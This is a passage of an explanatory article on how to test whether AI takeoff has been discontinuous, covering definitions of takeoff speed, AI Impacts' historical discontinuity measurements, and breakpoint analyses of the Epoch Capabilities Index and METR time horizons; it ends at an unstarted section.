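# Testing whether AI takeoff was discontinuous using dated, local indicators of change

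## What it means to call AI takeoff discontinuous

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level, or from economically important, to far beyond that. Writers define its start and end differently. A discontinuity is a departure from a stated metric's past trend that is too large for noise or a reasonable extrapolation of that trend to explain. Calling takeoff discontinuous therefore means claiming that AI progress or its effect on the economy departed from its trend in this way at some date. Some people have predicted such a break, and by 2026 others held that it had already happened. The claim that it has already happened can be checked if the metric is specified first.

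People who call AI takeoff discontinuous often don't say what they mean, and they mix three questions: how fast the change is, whether it departs from the earlier trend, and whether it is a change in the abilities of AI systems or in the economy around them. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

### Speed and continuity

The best-known definition of takeoff concerns only speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures how long it takes to get from a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence to one whose intelligence is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue of the term's uses). Takeoff is slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days.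 These categories do not depend on the trend before takeoff.

Bostrom also gave a simple model of the passage, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his fourth chapter, sets out as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, and a feedback loop sets in. Suppose, for simplicity, that effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays fixed. Intelligence then grows exponentially, so the curve keeps getting steeper but never breaks. If the doubling time is a few hours, takeoff could be over in days and still be continuous.

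The equation gives a discontinuity only if something changes abruptly. For example, Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could drop suddenly if a last key insight arrives when everything else is ready. He also suggests that a system might make large gains quickly by reading the whole internet or running on far more hardware. An objection in the discussion below the summary is that a project would probably have used up such easy gains on its way to human level. That seems right as a default, so anyone who expects a sudden gain needs to explain why it was out of reach until then.

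Later definitions compare progress directly with its past trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), from the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some metric of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls takeoff continuous if powerful AI arrives roughly along the path extrapolated from past progress.

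People kept using the older term "slow" for a takeoff that is merely smooth. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage, arguing that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one because AI helps to build better AI throughout, not just near the end. A comment under the post gives a similar case with numbers. Suppose superintelligence takes 10^34 arithmetic operations to train, and the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. Scaling alone covers the gap, and does so within a year if computing power grows fast enough. Bostrom would class that takeoff as moderate, though few people living through it would call it that. Another commenter notes that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and prefers to name a start point and an end point and give the time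 between them.

A takeoff can also be discontinuous but slow. If a capability measure that has been rising by 1 point a year suddenly starts rising by 3, it has clearly broken from its past trend, but it will still take twenty years to gain the 60 points that remain.

### Capability and economic effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, separates three moments in the life of a capability: when it first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workflows start to use it; and when it measurably affects productivity, labor markets or national security. The gaps between these moments can last decades. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.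 But the gaps can also be short for software, which spreads through the cloud. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The electricity example is therefore a poor guide to how long AI's effects will lag, but it shows why a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

Definitions of takeoff also differ in whether they measure capability or economic change. Bostrom's uses capability. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff by whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. As Sarma and colleagues point out, these definitions can diverge if capabilities advance rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. An index of model ability would then accelerate sharply while output stayed on its earlier trend. Capability could also improve steadily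 while businesses adopted each modest improvement so quickly that the economy changed a great deal. A break in a benchmark series is therefore evidence about benchmarks, and drawing an economic conclusion from it requires a further argument.

### One index, three shapes

A level jump is a one-off rise above the trend, after which progress may continue at the old rate. A change of rate is a lasting change in the slope, with or without a jump. Growth can also accelerate steadily, with no single moment when the rate shifts abruptly. All three can put a new observation above the old trend line, but they have very different consequences.

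An invented index of AI ability has risen by 15 points a year and now stands at 100. In case A, it gains 10 extra points once, midway through the second year, and then resumes its old slope. In case B, its slope doubles to 30 points a year four months into the second year. In case C, its slope rises a little every year, so the index gains 18 points in the first year, 21 in the second, 24 in the third, and so on.

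| End of year | Old trend | Case A: one-off gain | Case B: slope doubles | Case C: slope creeps up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 118 |
| 2 | 130 | 140 | 140 | 139 |
| 3 | 145 | 155 | 170 | 163 |
| 4 | 160 | 170 | 200 | 190 |

By the end of year 2 there are two new observations, and the latest is 140, 140 or 139, depending on the case. If the index is accurate only to within three points, you can't tell which case you are observing. You can say that something has happened, because 10 points above the line is more than the error. But the jump and the doubled slope have produced identical data so far, and the 3 points that set case C apart at the end of year 1 could easily be noise.

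The one-off gain can be identified a year later, because the index has gone back to adding 15 points. The other two cases take much longer to separate. If the table is extended, the gap between them never exceeds 10 points through year 7, when they stand at 290 and 289. After that, the creeping slope is ahead by more each year. The difference would matter a great deal to someone planning for year 10, but they could easily be unable to see it for most of the intervening time.

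Researchers need a convention for deciding when the expected rate has changed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the expected rate unchanged after a single surprising point and recognizes a faster trend only after two in a row, starting the new trend at the third point. Applied to the table, this convention separates case A from case B at the end of year 3. It is a sensible rule of thumb, but when the rate really has changed, a researcher who follows it will go on expecting the old rate for a while.

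It is unclear whether Case C contains a discontinuity at all. AI Impacts considers a loop in which AI speeds up AI research and concludes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. If growth became fast enough soon enough, though, it would look much like one to the people watching. If the slope had been rising slowly since long before year 0, a gentle curve would have fitted the old data better than a straight line and would have predicted a reading of roughly 139. The apparent break would then come entirely from fitting a straight line to data that curved.

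### What dates and narrow scope are good for

A dated indicator is a measurement whose observations have calendar dates, so an analyst can place a claimed break in time. This is useful mainly because causes come before their effects, so the analyst can rule out any proposed cause that came after the break. If a company's output started to climb faster in March and its engineers got a new AI tool in June, the tool did not start the climb.

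However, recorded dates can be later than the changes they mark. A model's release date is when the public got access to it, and the capability may have existed inside the company for months by then. When AI Impacts knows only that some progress happened between 2010 and 2015, it records that progress under 2015. This convention gives the latest possible date, so a cause may seem to come too early or too late only because the recorded date is wrong.

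A local indicator measures one company, task family, occupation, industry or country, rather than a total such as world output. (In arguments about takeoff, "local" often means that a single AI project pulls ahead of the rest of the world.) Local indicators can show changes that are hard to see in totals. If an industry that makes up half a percent of an economy doubles its output in one year, total output rises by only an extra half a percentage point, which is well within the range of an ordinary good year.

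Narrow indicators are harder to generalize from. In a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group that Sarma and colleagues describe, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the work was within the model's range, but did substantially worse when it was outside that range. Two local indicators from the same firm and the same model would have moved in opposite directions, so a break in one does not justify inferring a break in the other, let alone in the economy.

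Analysts may also pick a series because it suits their conclusion. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular grocery store to one researcher's street, which jumped when her household found out that the store had the cheapest seltzer. That discontinuity is large but unimportant. A more realistic version of the problem involves no bad faith. If analysts check 200 narrow series, and each check has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, they should expect to find about ten breaks even if nothing has changed. Closely related series also don't count as separate confirmations. If explosive power per gram has jumped, for example, then explosive power per gram per person needed to set off the bomb has probably jumped too, but the two jumps should count as one discovery.

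### The parts of a test

Every test of a claimed break must specify a metric, a baseline trend, a breakpoint, the size of the break, an observation window and, if the claim is causal, a cause.

The metric has to be more specific than people tend to expect. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts' candidates include the cotton a machine can process per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton that users actually process per worker per day, and the value of cotton. One invention could greatly increase the laboratory figure but barely change the value of cotton. For AI, the metric could similarly be a model's score on a test, what a programmer gets done with the model, or what the programmer's firm earns.

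The baseline trend is the extrapolation of past data with which new observations are compared. Choosing it requires most of the judgment, because an analyst has to decide whether the past data follow a straight line or a curve, and how much of the data to include. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster who extrapolated the technological progress of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s, but someone who sees history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, could regard the same acceleration as a continuation of the trend. No calculation can determine which baseline is right. A new metric has no baseline at all, and AI Impacts excludes cases where something goes from zero to one because any first step is infinitely large relative to a record of no progress.

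The breakpoint is the date at which the analyst allows the fitted trend to change level or slope. The analyst can take that date from outside the data, such as the day a company adopted a tool, or search for the date that makes the bend look biggest. A search will nearly always find an apparent break, so a break found that way needs stronger evidence. The analyst also needs to compare the size of the break with the ordinary scatter of the series. A jump of 10 points above the line stands out when readings usually miss it by 2, but not when they usually miss it by 12.

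The observation window is the period the data cover before and after the breakpoint. In the invented index, two new annual readings were enough to detect a departure but far too few to identify its shape. This limits what we can learn about the most recent breaks, which are the ones people most want to know about.

Attribution, or finding the cause of a break, is separate from measuring it. A measured break might come from AI assistance, more computing power, more spending, or several of these arriving in the same quarter, and the curve alone cannot distinguish them. Greater use of AI also might not produce a break. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI could take over a growing share of AI research while the trend line stays straight, because the extra automation may be needed to keep progress at its present pace.

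## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. This puts a 10-point jump on an index of AI ability on the same scale as a 60-kelvin jump in the temperature at which a material loses its electrical resistance. Between 2015 and 2020, the group used this measure to search the history of technology for discontinuities, hoping to learn how common they are and how strongly to expect one in AI.

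### The calculation

A researcher chooses a metric and collects dated records for it, usually the best value anyone had reached by each date. If sources put a record somewhere between 10 and 12, AI Impacts enters 10. The researcher then works out the previous rate of progress, which is the average yearly gain between the last record and some earlier one. That earlier record need not be the first. If a series was flat until 1967 and then became steep, the researcher may calculate the rate from 1967. The size of a jump is then:

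years ahead = (new value − expected value) / previous rate

The expected value is the last record plus the previous rate of progress multiplied by the years since that record. In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units five years ago and progress had been running at 2 units a year, so the expected value is 610. A new record of 800 is 190 units above that, or 95 years of progress at the previous rate.

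The invented index of AI ability was rising by 15 points a year, so a reading 10 points above the line is 10/15 of a year, or eight months, ahead. Analysts made the same calculation in 2026 for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

If the trend is exponential, the researcher uses ratios in place of differences:

years ahead = ln(new value / last record) / growth rate − years since last record

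AI Impacts treats a trend as a straight line if it does not curve upward, favors an exponential in doubtful cases, and generally doesn't look for a better-fitting curve. It also subtracts the elapsed years, so a metric that stands still for a century and then catches up to the trend all at once is zero years ahead.

The slower the earlier trend, the more years of progress a given jump represents. In 1987 a newly discovered ceramic raised the highest known superconducting temperature from around 30 kelvin to more than 90. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and AI Impacts puts the jump at 140 years of earlier progress. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate a 60 kelvin increase would have taken about ten years.

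AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it equals at least 100. These thresholds suit pyramids and ships better than AI, because in a field that moves quickly, a jump that everyone notices could still equal far less than ten years of earlier progress. On the invented index, which started at 100, a jump would have to be 150 points to reach even the lower threshold.

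In the last step, a researcher uses judgment, not a formula, to decide whether the new record is clearly outside any plausible continuation of an established trend, and if so calls the discontinuity robust. A record can be 200 years ahead of the best-guess line without being a robust discontinuity if the earlier data are too sparse or noisy to make that line trustworthy.

### What the search found

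AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends (some accounts of the results count 37). Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century in at least one trend:

| Event | Metric | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
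| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
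| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. A further 48 caused less clear jumps. Because one event can move several trends, the 63 events produced 88 discontinuities. The researchers classed only 20 of these as robust, and that classification rested on their judgment.

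Some of the clear jumps came from smooth trends. Until 1957 the fastest way to get a bomb across the Atlantic was by plane. Rockets were improving faster than planes, but they didn't enter the comparison until they had the range to cross an ocean. A missile that coasts that far has to travel at thousands of knots, so a large jump in transatlantic speed was unavoidable once rockets had the range. Grace (2020), who reported the results in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. A metric can therefore jump even when the technology behind it improves gradually.

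This measure can fail to show a sudden change in the rate of progress. Land speed records rose by 1.8 mph a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled car, and then by 164 mph a year. Yet no single record was even ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records, because the new ones came so close together. Splitting the history into several lines does produce jumps of 12 to 25 years, but the change in rate matters more, and finding it requires comparing slopes.

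Jumps and changes of rate tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method probably produces some of this overlap, because when the rate rises between two records, the second will be above the old trend line and count as a jump. Even so, a jump is some reason to expect more fast progress.

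### One ship, four centuries or eleven years

The Great Eastern, an iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat when it was launched. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This comparison is reasonable because the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern, the RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship, so the trend for all ships can't have been much steeper than the Navy's.

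HMS Duke of Wellington set the Navy's record in 1852 at 3,759 tons, by an old measure of cargo capacity. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, 6.1 times as much. AI Impacts calculates that it was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend, which implies that the record had been growing by about 0.43 percent a year. At that rate, a 6.1-fold increase takes about 422 years, and 6 had passed since 1852. Using the ship's weight instead gives a lead of 407 years.

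But an exponential may be the wrong curve. The warship data also fit a hyperbola:

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. On this curve 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line, and it reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. The Great Eastern is then only 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by weight. None of the warships is more than ten years ahead of the hyperbola on either measure, whereas eleven are at least ten years ahead by tonnage if AI Impacts assumes linear and then exponential growth.

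The figure of 11 years is the most that any ship could have been ahead by tonnage, whatever its size, because in 1858 the hyperbola was 11 years from infinity. The hyperbola's prediction was also badly wrong, since more than forty years passed before anyone built a longer ship. By 1858 the Navy's ships had already beaten AI Impacts' exponential baseline by ten years or more on seven occasions, starting in 1701, which suggests that this baseline was too flat. The Great Eastern was plainly an extraordinary ship, but the figure of 400 years depends on the chosen curve as well as on the ship.

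*Discontinuous Progress*, a separate investigation by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, puts the ship about 40 years ahead by length. This figure presumably comes from his observation that other ships took 41 years to overtake it, which would mean he used a different method as well as a different metric. Measuring length instead of volume should not matter much by itself. A ship with six times the volume and the same shape is 1.8 times as long, but if lengths have been growing at a third of the rate of volumes, it is the same number of years ahead by either measure.

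### The metric and the money

Even the largest jump can disappear when the metric changes. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, and in 1945 one plane could destroy a city. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak.

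There is an economic reason to expect metrics closer to value to be smoother. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 meters a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed could jump while the value a buyer gets for the money barely changed. The collected trends weakly support this expectation. Product features, such as ship size or a gun's firing rate, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. Only three trends approximated overall value. None had a discontinuity, but their data were poor enough to hide one.

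Spending can also cause a jump. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. One dispute in the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a 2020 post by Sempere, was whether a jump like that should count as technological. Sempere had suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from that year, might be a discontinuity. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the largest language model of a few months before.

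One commenter replied that OpenAI had spent more and got roughly the improvement expected from earlier models, so any discontinuity would have been in spending. He also considered the extreme case of a secret government project costing $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest AI projects at the time. Computing power for the largest projects was growing so fast that even this one would have been slightly less than four years ahead, well below AI Impacts' threshold. Another commenter answered that several historical jumps had also come from spending, and that a model could be on trend in predicting text while jumping ahead at writing code.

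Spending should be part of the explanation for a jump, but excluding every jump that money caused would remove some of the clearest cases in the collection. The trillion-dollar example mainly shows that a ten-year threshold is a bad fit for AI, since most people would consider a four-year lead over the rest of the field remarkable.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found the ten large jumps by deliberately looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and looking through image search results for abrupt graphs, then dropped many for lack of data. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity, but because of how the trends were chosen, that share should not be generalized to all technologies. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls its figures a loose upper bound. The bound is loose because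 the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

The frequency of jumps also depends on whether one measures it against years or against progress. On average, each trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, but such jumps supplied an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. If a technology makes centuries' worth of ordinary progress in a decade, the yearly rate could greatly understate the chance of a jump.

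Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. After reading mostly Wikipedia articles, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for size and robustness, which gave him 4 technologies in 50, and he rounded that up to about 10 percent.

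Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are worse. He had no data series for most of the technologies, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts project noted that the group had studied eight of the fifty technologies and found large robust discontinuities in three, a higher share than the 32 percent in its own collection. But entries such as "robotics" cover many technologies, and the more an entry covers, the more likely it is that at least one of them jumped. The rate for any particular metric could be much lower. Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, since a true rate of 32 percent would produce three out of eight 27 percent of the time.

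### The odds for AI

In February 2018, AI Impacts wrote that it knew of no compelling argument to expect a large discontinuity in AI progress above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considered the question open. When it first put the base rate that low, it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. By April 2020 it had verified many more, and Grace wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". AI Impacts still kept the phrase "extremely low" when it last updated the page in May 2020. The phrase is defensible as a description of the rate per year, but hard to reconcile with large discontinuities accounting for 14 percent of progress.

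AI Impacts also answered several arguments that AI is a special case. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a huge gain at once. The group replied that people have invented many simple things without causing a discontinuity, and that it had seen no strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than those. Another argument is that the owner of the first AI system with human-level abilities could quickly run a vast number of copies. But all software can be copied quickly, and new programs usually replace slightly worse ones that were already just as widely copied. Copying can magnify a jump in quality, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

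There was little direct evidence from AI. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress in the strength of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. It also found none when AlexNet, a neural network, did much better than its rivals at labeling images in 2012, but the earlier trend in that contest was only two years long. The group said that a substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a metric that people had already been trying to improve, would raise its estimate.

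Sempere started from his 10 percent and raised it to 30 percent for a large and robust discontinuity in AI at some point. If one happens at all, he put the chance at perhaps 2 percent a year. He said he had not adjusted the figure in a principled way. His estimate covers the whole history of the field, so a jump near human-level AI in particular should be less likely, unless there is a special reason to expect one there.

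Other critics thought the exercise unhelpful. A commenter on Sempere's post complained that anyone who searches enough archives can find a smooth curve behind almost any event, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a related objection. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports better results on some benchmark when the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15, but society is transformed when it goes from 66 to 200. Researchers who later work out the right metric will find that the rate never changed.

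This is a serious objection to using a smooth capability curve as reassurance. It is a weaker objection to the measure itself, because the IQ series in the example is continuous and the effect on society is abrupt. A researcher with dated records of both could calculate a separate number of years for each. The harder problem is that nobody in the year of the minor journal article knows which series to record.

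## Testing whether AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024

By early 2026, two widely used measures of AI ability seemed to show that progress had sped up during 2024: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The research group Epoch AI calculates the ECI by combining each model's scores on dozens of benchmarks into a single number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Both measures are estimated with statistical models, so a change in either trend could reflect analysts' modeling choices as well as a change in AI.

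### From benchmark scores to an index

Most benchmarks are informative only for a short time. At first nearly every model scores close to zero, and within a few years the best models score close to 100 percent. To get a longer record, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. If one model scores 90 percent on an easy test and 10 percent on a hard one, and another scores 40 percent on the hard test, we can estimate how the second model would do on the easy test without running it. Their equation is:

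score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, which is how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If its ability is half a unit higher, it scores 62 percent on a benchmark with discrimination 1 and 82 percent on one with discrimination 3. Exam designers have long used almost the same equation to compare students who answered different questions.

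A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and computing power, so the method does not force ability to rise in a straight line or to bend. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the ECI uses the same approach with nearly 40 benchmarks, and its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

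The choice of those two numbers can't create a bend, because it only moves or stretches the whole scale, but uneven units could. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same gain as going from 85 to 100. If points near the top of the ECI stand for smaller gains than points near the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration. The size of a unit is set by the logistic equation, which is an assumption. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the fit was about equally good, so the scores don't show which scale is right.

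A single number also doesn't show whether a model is better at some skills than others. Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The index can therefore rise faster because developers concentrate on the skills its benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues checked for a crude form of this by comparing benchmarks that major developers had publicized with ones they hadn't. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicized set, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. The small gap is mildly reassuring that publicized scores aren't inflated, but the unpublicized benchmarks could still reward the same skills.

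The list of benchmarks keeps changing too. Seven more entered the index in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Each addition requires refitting the index, which can slightly change the scores of old models.

### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, each with an estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. A model usually attempts each task eight times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation for its chance of success:

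probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this equation t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic equation again, except that human time now supplies the difficulty. The 80 percent horizon follows from the same curve:

80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 0.6, for example, the 80 percent horizon is a tenth of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about one hour. These hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the model may need far less time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

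Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts take their logarithm before looking for a break in the trend. Growth with a constant doubling time then appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Ho and colleagues found that benchmark ability predicts the logarithm of the horizon well for models that appear in both datasets, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

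### Fitting two slopes

The simplest way to test for a change of rate is to compare a straight line with a line that bends once:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The final term is zero until the breakpoint, so the slope is b before it and b + c afterwards. The two segments must meet at τ, so the equation allows a change of rate but no jump in level.

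Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this equation to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, then fitted a trend to only the 17 that set a new record on the index. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, excluding the first and last tenth of the period, and found that April 8, 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. That is 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds up to a 90 percent acceleration.

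A line that bends will always fit at least as well as one that doesn't, so the analysts also needed to charge for the extra flexibility. They used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood measures how well the line fits, k is the number of parameters, and n is the number of data points. A lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters, while the bent line has four (a starting level, two slopes and a date). With 17 points, the two extra parameters added 5.7 to the BIC and the better fit lowered it by about 9, so it fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this drop into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would turn even odds on a bend into almost 6 to 1 and is decent but far from overwhelming evidence.

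Searching for the date weakens the evidence somewhat, for the same reason that checking many series does. If the true trend is straight and each date has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, an analyst who tests ten unrelated dates has a 40 percent chance of at least one. Neighboring dates give nearly identical lines, so testing 5,000 candidates is equivalent to running far fewer than 5,000 separate tests, but it still creates many more chances for a false alarm than testing one date. The BIC penalizes the breakpoint as if it were an ordinary parameter, which may not fully correct for the search.

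Epoch AI also refitted the trend to 2,000 random resamples of the data, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80 percent of them. The 90 percent intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. However, resampling preserves any bend in the original data, whether real or accidental, so this check can show how much the estimate depends on particular AI models but not how often a straight trend would produce such a bend by chance.

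The best-fitting breakpoint is in April 2024, but it is compatible with a speedup that began in September with a jump in the index. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and many people credit them with the speedup. They couldn't have started it if the April date were exact. But the equation can't represent a jump, because it forces the two segments to meet. Suppose the index jumped by about 3 points in September and also began to rise 7 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the steeper line would meet the old one about five months earlier, in April.

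For METR's time horizons, the same procedure gave a smaller and later acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI considers the two results consistent. Both show an acceleration in roughly the same year, though October falls outside the interval for the index's breakpoint.

### A test of the detector

To find out how often such a method gives the right answer, Ho and colleagues simulated a decade of AI progress in which the answer was known. In a typical run, they created 600 models with random release dates and let ability rise by about 0.55 units a year, the rate in the real data, until the start of 2027, when the rate doubled. They also created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, discarded scores below 5 percent or above 95 percent, and added random noise.

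They then ran their usual method on the scores alone to estimate the abilities and the breakpoint. They counted a detection if the slope after the breakpoint exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a doubling in the rate of improvement two to three months after the doubling began. Noise affected this delay most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that accelerated mattered less, with detection 27 percent faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold speedup hardly any sooner than a twofold one.

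These delays seem short, but Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one in 38 percent of cases on average, with rates ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If progress accelerated in 20 of 100 periods and the method detected all 20, it would also falsely detect an acceleration in about 30 of the other 80, so most of its detections would be wrong. The researchers therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not as proof of one.

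The simulation was also an easy test of the method, because the true trend had exactly the shape the method is designed to detect, two straight lines with one bend. Real progress may not follow that shape.

On the real data, the method put a breakpoint in April 2024, with ability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the preset factor of 2 required for a detection. Including sparser data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7. Ratios of 1.95 and 2 are effectively the same finding, so a verdict of "detected" can depend heavily on an arbitrary threshold.

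Economists have methods with much lower false-alarm rates. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, extrapolate the old trend one step at a time and test whether each new observation falls too far from it. They ran 10,000 simulations with 80 observations before the break. When the slope changed by at least four times the typical noise, their test flagged the first new observation more than 90 percent of the time. Detecting a change of twice the noise took two observations. With no break, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the 1 percent they had chosen. A second observation also helps show whether the first miss was an outlier, a level shift or a new slope.

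But AI analysts don't have data like that. The 17 records on the ECI came about three months apart, so a slope change of 7 points a year adds less than 2 points between consecutive records. The uncertainty on a single model's score is often larger than that. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Several years of records after the break would help more than better statistics would.

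### Predicting data the curves had not seen

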